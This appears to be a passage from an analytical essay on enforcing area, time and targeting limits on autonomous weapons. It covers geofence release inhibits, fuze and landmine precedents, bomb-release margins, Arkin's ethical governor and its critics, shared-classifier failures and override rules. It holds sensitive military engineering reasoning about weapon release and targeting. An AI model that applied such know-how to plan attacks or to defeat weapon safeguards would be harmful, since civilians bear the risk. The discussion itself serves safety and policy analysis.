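One compromise is to tighten the inhibit gradually. After losing GPS, the monitor could continue with inertial sensors and widen its estimate of the position error. If the estimate started at 5 metres and grew by half a metre a second, it would reach 35 metres after a minute. The aircraft would then have to be 30 metres farther from a protected area to release a weapon. The monitor would soon block release near a boundary, but could allow it for some time in the middle of a large permitted area.

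Asking the operator, as the directive allows, creates a similar difficulty. An operator who wants to extend an attack by ten minutes must send the monitor a new time limit, so the monitor has to accept messages during the flight. Safeguard avoids the risk of accepting such messages by using only limits loaded before take-off. A weapon monitor could require a secret key for any message that relaxed a limit, but the operator would still need a working radio link. If the link failed, the monitor would have to end the engagement at the original deadline.

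### Safety features that weapons already have

Armed forces already accept devices that prevent a weapon from working even when someone has commanded it to fire. The closest precedent is the fuze, the part of a munition that sets off the explosive. The US military's fuze safety standard, MIL-STD-1316, requires at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent the fuze from arming unintentionally. A different physical condition must unlock each one, and at least one must respond to something that happens after launch begins.

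In an artillery shell, for example, the sustained acceleration of firing can release the first lock, and the shell's rapid spin can release the second. A dropped shell may get a hard jolt, but the jolt is too short to release the first lock, and the shell doesn't spin. Until both locks open, a barrier can keep the small detonator from setting off the main charge. The fuze also delays arming until the shell is far enough from the gun to protect the crew.

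The standard also allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that the fuze arms or fires before anyone intentionally starts the arming sequence. Two locks that each fail once in 1,000 times can meet this target only if their failures are independent, which is why the standard calls for locks that depend on different physical conditions rather than two copies of the same lock.

Other interlocks depend on location or direction. Many combat aircraft have a switch in the landing gear that prevents weapon release on the ground. Warships have firing cut-outs, which break a gun's firing circuit when the gun points at the ship's own structure. A cut-out is a stay-out region measured in angles, which the gun can swing through but cannot fire in.

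These devices show that an independent release inhibit is practical, but a geographical limit is harder to enforce. A fuze can sense acceleration and spin directly, and a gun mount can measure its direction. A geofence monitor has to calculate the aircraft's position and compare it with a map, and the position or the map can be wrong. A fuze also usually needs to arm only once, whereas an aircraft may enter and leave a permitted area many times.

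Commanders have good reason to want fuze locks and cut-outs, which protect their own forces from accidents with their weapons. They have less reason to want a stay-out region around a hospital, which protects other people and may prevent an attack they want to make. The fuze precedent is therefore stronger evidence about engineering than about whether armed forces would accept such a limit.

#### A time limit in an existing treaty

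The CCW's 1996 rules on landmines already include a time limit that a device must enforce. The limit applies to anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. At least 90% of activated mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that disables it, for example by exhausting its battery. After 120 days, no more than one in 1,000 activated mines may still work.

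If the main mechanism fails in 10% of mines, the backup can fail in no more than p of those, where

0.10 × p = 0.001, so p = 0.01.

A backup with a failure rate of 1% is therefore enough, even if the main mechanism barely meets its target. In a field of 1,000 mines, up to 100 might remain dangerous after a month, but only one after four months. The backup can also be simple, because a mine that needs battery power to fire becomes inoperable when the battery runs out. States have therefore been able to agree on a time limit with a measurable failure rate, although a mine, unlike an unmanned aircraft, does not need to navigate.

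#### Loitering munitions and missiles

Some fielded weapons have limits on area or time, but manufacturers publish little about how the weapons enforce them. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that homes in on radar signals, searches an area that its operators choose before launch and, according to public descriptions, destroys itself if it finds no target. The British Brimstone missile can limit its search for vehicles to a set area and destroy itself if it finds none there. These descriptions don't specify whether a separate assured monitor or the weapon's main software enforces the area.

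Every loitering munition also has a time limit set by its fuel or battery. This limit is reliable, but it can still let the munition reach a very large area. A munition that flies for 20 minutes at 30 m/s could end up anywhere within 36 km of its launch point, a circle of about 4,100 km². If the commander meant it to search a square with 2-km sides, that circle is about 1,000 times the intended area.

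### A fence for the aircraft is not a fence for its weapons

A bomb keeps moving forward after release, and its effects spread out from where it lands. The monitor must allow for both. If the aircraft is flying level towards a protected area and drag and wind are ignored, the distance at which it must stop allowing release is

M = v√(2h/g) + R + e + vδ,

where the first term is the distance travelled during a fall from height h at speed v, as in the Safeguard example, R is the effects radius, e is the position error and δ (delta) is the delay before release.

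In an invented case, an aircraft flies at 20 m/s and a height of 100 metres. A bomb takes about 4.5 seconds to fall and travels 90 metres forward. The effects radius is 50 metres, the position error is 5 metres, and a delay of 0.2 seconds adds 4 metres. The monitor must therefore withhold release within about 149 metres of the protected area.

| Speed | Height | Travel during the fall | Distance within which release must be withheld |
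|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100 m | 0 m | 55 m |
| 10 m/s | 100 m | 45 m | 102 m |
| 20 m/s | 100 m | 90 m | 149 m |
| 40 m/s | 100 m | 181 m | 244 m |
| 20 m/s | 400 m | 181 m | 240 m |

A fence designed only for the aircraft would use a smaller distance. If the same aircraft lost power, it would also travel about 90 metres before hitting the ground, so a Safeguard-style monitor, allowing for the delay and position error, would end the flight 99 metres from the protected area. At 120 metres, the aircraft would comply with its fence. But if it received a release command there, the bomb would land about 26 metres from the protected area, putting the area well within the bomb's effects radius.

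The same calculation applies to an area in which weapons are allowed. If their effects must stay inside a square with 1-km sides, and the monitor applies the 149-metre margin along every edge, the aircraft can release only in a smaller square with 702-metre sides, about 49% of the original area. With 500-metre sides, only 16% would remain, and with sides below 298 metres, no release would be possible.

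A more precise monitor could predict where the bomb would land and check that point's distance from the protected area. In the example, the predicted landing point would have to be at least 59 metres away, to cover the effects radius, the position error and the delay. An aircraft could then release a bomb closer to a school when flying away from it than when flying towards it. Around a single small building, this reduces the forbidden area by a factor of about six, from a circle with a radius of 149 metres to one with a radius of 59 metres.

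The simpler rule still has the advantage of needing less data. If the designer knows the aircraft's highest speed and height, the monitor can apply a fixed margin using only the aircraft's position. Predicting the landing point also requires the correct speed, direction and height, the bomb's drag, and the wind. A 180-degree error in direction would put the predicted landing point 90 metres behind the aircraft instead of 90 metres ahead.

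#### Choosing the effects radius

R is the number in the formula most open to dispute, because a weapon's effects have no sharp edge. The US M67 hand grenade can typically kill within 5 metres and injure within 15 metres, but some fragments travel up to 230 metres. A designer could defend any of these distances, depending on how much risk to people in the protected area is acceptable. Whoever approves the weapon's use must choose the radius, which the monitor can then enforce.

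The target can also make the effects larger. Outlook India reported that investigators believed the software in the Zaporizhzhia drone had selected propane tanks. Burning fuel or a second explosion can cause harm well beyond the warhead's own radius. A monitor without information about what the weapon will hit has to use a radius for the worst plausible target, or some effects may cross the boundary.

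Guided weapons need much larger margins. Suppose a glide bomb released at 1,000 metres travels 5 metres forward for each metre it descends. It could land up to 5 km away, and if its guidance failed, it might turn in any direction. If the monitor blocked release within 5 km of every protected area, the bomb would be unusable in most inhabited places. The alternatives are to assure the bomb's guidance or to give the bomb its own monitor, which could keep the warhead unarmed if the bomb left its planned path.

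### Terminating an armed aircraft

NASA designed Safeguard for flights over empty ground, but an armed aircraft may be flying over a town. Cutting its power there would drop the aircraft and its weapons somewhere nobody chose as a target.

An unarmed fuze should prevent most warheads from exploding on impact, but burning fuel can still set off the explosives later, and an unexploded warhead may injure people who find it or supply an enemy with explosive. If the weapon destroys itself in the air instead, its fragments fall over a wider area. Launch site operators can clear the area below a rocket in case its flight has to be terminated, but a military commander can rarely do the same for a weapon.

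The termination boundary must also be farther from the protected area if the payload could explode in the crash. In the invented example, a monitor would end an unarmed aircraft's flight 99 metres from the area. With an explosive payload, the monitor would need to add the payload's 50-metre effects radius and end the flight at 149 metres. For a large bomb, the extra distance could be several times the distance that the aircraft travels as it falls.

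When an armed aircraft nears a limit, the monitor should therefore first inhibit weapon release, then send the aircraft back to base or to a safe holding area. The directive's requirement to "terminate the engagement" fits this order, because an attack can end without ending the flight. Dropping the bombs unarmed over empty ground may sometimes be safer than landing with them, but this would require another assured location and an inhibit that allows release only there.

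Returning to base depends on the flight controls, so it may be impossible after an autopilot failure. Termination can then be the least harmful choice, for example if an armed drone is flying out of control towards a city and the ground below it is empty. The US pilot who shot down the runaway Reaper over Afghanistan did so for a similar reason, to keep it from crossing the border. If the drone is already over a village, cutting the power may be worse than letting it continue.

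A monitor could distinguish these cases only roughly. Before the flight, the operator could load areas where a crash would be acceptable, and the monitor could delay termination until the aircraft was over one of them. Someone would still have to decide in advance what the monitor should do if the aircraft was about to cross its boundary and no such area was within reach. The safer choice may depend on whether the aircraft still carries weapons. The monitor could use the counter on the release circuit to switch to a different termination rule once the aircraft had dropped all its weapons.

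## Could it also enforce the rules on who may be attacked?

An onboard monitor could keep a bomb inside a permitted area, but it could not establish that the people there are lawful targets. That depends on two rules of the law of war, distinction and proportionality, and applying them requires facts that a position sensor does not measure. Some researchers have still tried to build a runtime check for these rules. The best-known attempt is the "ethical governor", which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his group at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed in the late 2000s.

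### Distinction and proportionality

Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and to attack only combatants and military objects. Proportionality requires them to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and forbids an attack if the harm would be excessive. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, from ICRAC, a group of researchers who campaign on military robots, describes a continuing disagreement over whether autonomous weapons could satisfy either rule.

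A person's status can change while their position stays the same. A soldier who drops a rifle and surrenders becomes protected at once, and a civilian who picks up the rifle and joins the fighting loses protection while taking part. Objects raise a similar problem. *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (Sharkey, 2012) gives the example of the Harpy, which can check a radar signal against a database of friendly radars but cannot determine whether the radar is at an anti-aircraft site or on the roof of a school.

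An operator can draw a stay-out region around a protected place with fixed coordinates, such as a hospital or a cemetery, and the monitor then enforces that part of the law as an area limit. This works only for places that someone has mapped, so it cannot protect an ambulance or a family on the road.

Sharkey, a roboticist who wants a ban on autonomous targeting, divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to choose the weapon and aim point that do the least harm once someone has decided to attack, and the US military already has software that helps with this. The hard problem is to decide whether the attack is justified. He imagines a strike near a school with 200 children, where the software's choice of bomb reduces the deaths from 200 to 50 but does not show that 50 deaths are acceptable.

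Military advantage also has no unit of measurement. Suppose two identical army trucks are each parked 60 metres from a house with a family inside. One carries rockets that soldiers will fire at a town within the hour, and the other carries spare tyres. The blast radius and the number of civilians at risk could be the same for both, yet an attack that is lawful against the rockets might be unlawful against the tyres.

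### How the ethical governor works

Arkin named his design after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe bounds. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), researchers generally regard Arkin's design as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. His governor is a separate module between a robot's control software and its weapons, and every command to use lethal force must pass through it. In F3269's terms, the control software is the complex function, the governor is the safety monitor, and the recovery function is to hold fire and continue the mission.

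The governor applies two kinds of constraint. Prohibitions forbid an attack and come mainly from the laws of war. Obligations require an attack and come from the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when to use force on a particular mission. Each constraint has a plain-language description and a logical formula. One prohibition applies when a target the robot has identified is close to a cultural landmark.

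If F₁, F₂ and so on are the prohibitions, and O₁, O₂ and so on are the obligations, the basic rule is

permission to fire = not (F₁ or F₂ or …) and (O₁ or O₂ or …).

One prohibition is therefore enough to block an attack. The governor also withholds permission when no obligation applies. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) defend this strict rule by arguing that it helps to establish who is responsible for an attack, since people must have specified beforehand what the robot has to engage.

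Two further checks surround this rule. The robot's certainty about what it has identified must exceed a threshold that people set before the mission. The governor also searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that should do the least collateral damage, meaning unintended harm to civilians and their property. It then looks up whether the target is important enough to justify that damage:

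| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage allowed in the prototype |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

Arkin's group described these values as hypothetical. The search for the least harmful release addresses Sharkey's easy problem. People have to answer the hard problem beforehand, when they supply the table and the target's necessity score.

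#### Two simulated attacks

The group tested the governor in a simulation of an armed fixed-wing drone whose control software tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, based on a 2006 news report about a Taliban gathering, enemy fighters had assembled in a cemetery inside the permitted attack zone. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property.

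In the other scenario, an enemy convoy was between a hospital, an apartment building and a stationary taxi. The governor rejected release points that would have damaged either building. It found one that spared both, although the bomb might have killed the people in the taxi.

The simulation assumed that the fighters and the convoy had been correctly identified, so it tested the governor's logic, not whether a robot could recognise a lawful target. The results depended mostly on position, such as whether targets were inside the attack zone or close to the cemetery, and whether the hospital was within the blast radius. The landing-point monitor described earlier could also have blocked the cemetery attack. The demonstrations are therefore better evidence for area limits than for a check on who may be attacked.

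The same is true of some later work. In a collection from UNODA (2017), the UN's disarmament office, Arkin describes how researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School used similar constraints on undersea vehicles. Their tests checked that a vehicle could complete a search while avoiding off-limits regions.

The US Army Research Office funded the governor, but Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon intended to use it. In the UNODA collection, he said such ethical software was probably "a decade or two away" from use in battle.

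### The critics and Arkin's replies

Sharkey's main objection is that the governor relies entirely on information from other systems that nobody had yet built. It has no sensors of its own and cannot tell a wounded soldier from a baby. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) similarly argues that the robot has to classify a situation before it can apply any coded rule. If it classifies a civilian as a combatant, it will apply even correct rules to the wrong case.

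Even with better cameras, a programmer would need a definition of "civilian" that is precise enough to turn into code, and Sharkey argues that the law does not provide one. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and a 1977 addition to the conventions defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant.

The treatment of proportionality has drawn similar criticism. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) concludes that no known ethical governor could infer whether a response is proportional. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*, a 2013 article that shares much of Sharkey's argument, adds that rules of engagement are often ambiguous even to the soldiers who must follow them.

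That article also objects to the name of Arkin's proposed "guilt" variable, a number that increases with each ethical violation and eventually stops the robot from firing. The article suggests the more neutral "weapons disabler". The criticism is fair, because a lawmaker who hears that a robot can feel guilt may expect a kind of judgement that a counter and a threshold cannot provide.

*Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) makes the opposite criticism of the governor, warning that it could block so many legitimate attacks that the weapon would be ineffective. It also complains that the governor cannot learn, but this is an advantage for assurance. Arkin and colleagues kept neural-network-style machine learning out of the ethical components and did not allow learning to change the constraints during a mission. People can therefore inspect the rules before a flight, as they can with Safeguard's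 boundaries.

Arkin accepts much of the technical criticism. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he calls the work "baby-steps" and lists target discrimination among the unsolved problems. He also supports a moratorium on deployment until the technology meets international standards. He disagrees with his critics mainly about the standard a robot should meet. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear, anger or revenge, and he argues that a robot could save lives by doing better than they do, even if it still made mistakes. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* supports this standard, although it describes parts of his architecture as dated.

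Comparison with the average soldier is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to use a weapon, but applying it requires error rates for soldiers and machines in the same situations, which a simulation with perfect identification cannot supply. It is the wrong standard for a safety monitor, because it doesn't show the designer how often the monitor fails when the weapon is about to attack the wrong person.

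#### Narrow missions

Arkin's more practical reply is to use such weapons only where the decisions are simple. In *The Case For Banning Killer Robots* (Communications of the ACM), he suggests missions such as countering snipers or guarding the edge of a demilitarised zone. He favours using the weapons in wars between states rather than in counterinsurgency because they are less likely to encounter civilians.

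Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose that a classifier, the software that labels what the sensors detect, is right about 95% of combatants and 95% of civilians. How far anyone can trust the label "combatant" then depends on who is in the area:

| Combatants as a share of people present | Chance that a person labelled "combatant" is one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 90% | 99.4% |

In a town where one person in 100 is a combatant, about five out of six people the classifier labels as combatants are civilians. At a position where 90% of the people are military, the same classifier is wrong about only one in 170 of those it labels as combatants. An area limit can therefore make a targeting rule easier to satisfy, as long as someone has good, recent evidence of who is inside the area.

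In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow accepts part of this argument. He says the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have usually acknowledged, but he defends the intuition that something is wrong with it even there. He objects that Arkin's comparison with soldiers depends on a controversial moral framework that judges the weapon essentially by its results.

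### Proposals from 2026

Recent proposals move the check closer to the hardware or make the rules more precise, but they do not solve the problem of recognising a lawful target. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes turning rules of engagement, targeting directives and mission plans into executable clauses. A legal officer would review the clauses, and an interlock would apply them before the system acted. On physical systems, hardware would enforce them. The paper's worked example is a search-and-rescue drone in a fictional exercise, and it leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

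*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes a method for AI agents that help run military operations. It places a checker at the point where a model's output would become an action, and the checker blocks certain classes of action unless someone has authorised them. This is more like a release inhibit than an ethical governor, because the checker only has to confirm that an authorisation exists, not judge whether the person who gave it was right.

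The same work describes contracts that an agent must satisfy with at least a stated probability, because nobody can guarantee what such a system will do on every run. Even an agent that complies in 99% of its decisions has a 63% chance of at least one violation in 100 decisions, if its errors are independent.

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies runtime enforcement to social, legal and ethical rules. The rules keep a robot's behaviour within acceptable limits, much as a geofence keeps an aircraft within a region of airspace. Someone must still turn each principle into conditions that the robot can detect.

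### Which conditions carry over from the civil design

Civil run-time assurance depends on five conditions. A limit on where weapons may be used meets most of them, at least approximately, but a rule about who may be attacked meets few.

| Condition | Area limit | Targeting rule |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor can measure the limit | Yes | Only in part |
| Engineers can assure the inputs | Largely | Not if the rule depends on recognising a person's status |
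| A safe recovery always exists | Usually, before release | Usually, before release |
| The limit stays valid | Often for the whole mission | Sometimes only for seconds |
| Nobody is trying to defeat the monitor | No | No |

A monitor can measure some features relevant to a targeting rule, such as a radar's frequency or a ship's length. These features suggest that a target may be lawful, but they don't establish it, since a radar with the right frequency could be on the roof of a school. An area limit, by contrast, is defined by position, which the monitor can measure.

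A geofence's inputs are also easier to check than those of a classifier that recognises civilians. Engineers can compare independent position sensors and check a boundary file against a survey of the site. To assure the classifier, they would need to show that it works for people of every age, in any clothing, doing anything that civilians do in a war. They would also need a reliable record of who in their test data was a civilian, which may be disputed.

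A stay-out region around a hospital at 14:00 will normally still be in the right place at 14:30, but a targeting judgement can become wrong within seconds. Checking more often helps only until the weapon is released. After that, a soldier can still surrender while the bomb is falling, and in the 4.5 seconds that the bomb takes to fall in the earlier example, a passer-by can walk about 6 metres towards the target.

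The fifth condition fails for both kinds of limit. An area monitor can fall back on inertial sensors if an enemy jams satellite navigation, but a targeting monitor has no comparable fallback. It relies entirely on observing people and objects, and the enemy has a strong incentive to change how they look. Civilians can also resemble combatants without meaning to, as when farmers carry rifles to protect their animals.

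#### When the monitor shares the weapon's classifier

One apparent solution is for the monitor to use the weapon's own classifier. This brings back the common-cause failure that made built-in geofences unreliable. Suppose that the classifier wrongly labels 1% of civilians as combatants, and that the weapon would attack everyone with that label. Of 10,000 civilians whom it observes, the number it would attack by mistake depends on what the monitor uses:

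| Source of the monitor's identification | Share of the weapon's errors that the monitor misses | Civilians attacked by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | All | 100 |
| The weapon's classifier | All | 100 |
| A second classifier that repeats half of the errors | Half | 50 |
| A second classifier with independent errors at the same rate | 1% | 1 |

A monitor that reads the same label adds nothing, even if its code is perfect and it runs on a separate processor. The arrangement in the last row would be difficult to achieve, because two classifiers trained on similar pictures are likely to make similar mistakes. Raising the certainty threshold, as Arkin's design allows, helps only if the classifier tends to be less certain when it is wrong.

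The shared classifier also reduces the monitor's coverage. Under F3269, only assured detection counts towards coverage. If an unassured classifier is the only way to detect a civilian, the designer cannot count "a civilian is in the target area" as covered, however reliable the release switch is. The monitor can then cover only the limits it can measure without the classifier.

Coverage could grow in small steps. If engineers managed to assure a classifier that recognises one type of warship in open water and good visibility, a monitor could use it in those conditions. The monitor would have to block weapon release in fog, in harbour or against any other type of ship.

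### When holding fire is the safer choice

The best argument for trying an imperfect targeting monitor is that its recovery function, leaving the bomb on the rack, has mild consequences. Arkin points out that a robot, unlike a frightened soldier, does not need to shoot to protect itself when a target's identity is uncertain.

A monitor that can only block a weapon release cannot start an unlawful attack. If it wrongly approves a target, the weapon does what it would have done without the monitor, and if it wrongly rejects one, the attack does not happen. An unassured classifier could therefore still be useful as an extra veto, although the designer could not claim any coverage for it.

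The veto will protect civilians less if commanders take more risks because they have it. If it stops half of the mistaken attacks but commanders use the weapon twice as often near civilians, about as many civilians will die as before.

Holding fire is also not always safe. Warships carry automatic guns such as the Phalanx to shoot down incoming missiles. A missile 1,500 metres away and flying at 300 m/s will arrive in 5 seconds, and if a monitor wrongly withholds fire for that long, many of the crew could die. The same problem arises when a weapon is defending soldiers under attack, which Arkin and colleagues do not rule out, or protecting civilians from an armed group.

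In these cases both firing and not firing can kill people, so neither is a safe default. The designer has to limit wrongful blocks as strictly as wrongful approvals. If a monitor wrongly blocks one defensive shot in 50 and a ship has to fire at ten missiles, the monitor has an 18% chance of blocking at least one of those shots, assuming independent errors. Changing the default to "fire" would bring back the danger the monitor is supposed to prevent. It is better to limit the weapon to situations where identification is easier, such as fast objects heading towards a ship in an area closed to other traffic.

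### Does a limit set in advance count as human control?

Many governments and campaigners want people to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. They disagree about what this requires, particularly whether a commander who sets a boundary in advance controls the attacks a weapon later makes inside it.

Arkin comes closest to saying yes. In the UNODA collection, he writes that a human is still in the loop "at the highest level", because commanders define the mission for a robot as they do for a soldier. US policy is compatible with this view, since Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that keep to the area and period the commander intended. But in Communications of the ACM, Arkin also recommends overrides that people can use while the weapon is operating, "to ensure meaningful human control".

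Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) calls for a ban on weapons that select and engage targets without such control. Sharkey says that accountable commanders must make proportionality decisions themselves, using their experience and awareness of the situation. A commander who drew a boundary several hours earlier would lack that awareness, so Sharkey's argument implies that the boundary is not enough.

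The ICRC takes a position between these. After the Geneva conference in November 2026, it repeated that life-and-death decisions should never be "handed over to machines", according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A News reported that it wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the others. The limits on area and duration that it recommended in 2021 could therefore help control a weapon that attacks radars or warships, but they would not make a weapon that targets people acceptable to the ICRC.

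How much control a boundary gives a commander depends on what is inside it. Suppose a commander allows attacks on warships for ten minutes in a square of open sea, after checking that only two enemy ships are there. The commander has in effect considered every attack the weapon could make. If the same commander allows attacks for ten hours across a town, the weapon may encounter thousands of people the commander knows nothing about. The monitor can enforce both boundaries equally well, but the commander has decided on particular targets only in the first case.

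Enforcing the boundary still matters to people who think a boundary is not enough. If the weapon can leave the area or continue after the deadline, even the commander's limited decision does not bind it. People who demand a human decision on each target could use the same release inhibit and make a person's approval one of the conditions for closing the switch.

### Who may change or override the limits?

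Arkin and colleagues propose different rules for different changes. In general, they think it should be easy to stop an attack and hard to remove a restriction.

| Action | Who may take it |
|---|---|
| Write the rules of engagement and translate them into constraints | People who then accept responsibility for the result |
| Start a mission | A trained military operator who has accepted each obligation |
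| Stop an attack | One operator, immediately |
| Fire despite a prohibition | Two authorised people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, or nobody |

They doubt that anyone should be allowed to override a prohibition. Their argument for allowing it comes from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who recognises that leaders may override the laws of war when facing an "imminent catastrophe". Their design would explain each violation to the operator and automatically report the override to military lawyers and international authorities. But they say it may be wise to leave the override out, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing". Leaving it out is the better choice for a safety monitor, because a limit offers little protection if its users can remove it when they most want to attack.

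The logic table that combines the operator's and the governor's signals could be safer. In it, an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. If an operator orders a stop just as the governor changes its decision to "do not fire", the table, applied literally, would turn that refusal back into permission. The requirement for two people should prevent this, but only if the system treats overrides that permit firing separately from overrides that stop it. A dedicated stop signal that always blocks release would remove the problem.

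There is also little evidence about how well people would use these controls. In the group's feasibility test, an experimenter played an inexperienced user, and the software displayed the correct obligations and prohibitions. The test did not show whether a real operator would read and understand them or click through the screens. Arkin and colleagues were planning experiments on whether the advice made users more likely to follow the law.

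Requiring two people to approve protects well against one person's recklessness or slip of the hand. It protects less well against mistaken identification, because the operator and the superior may be watching the same video and relying on the same classifier label. To make the second approval more independent, the superior would need another source of information about the target and enough time to consult it.
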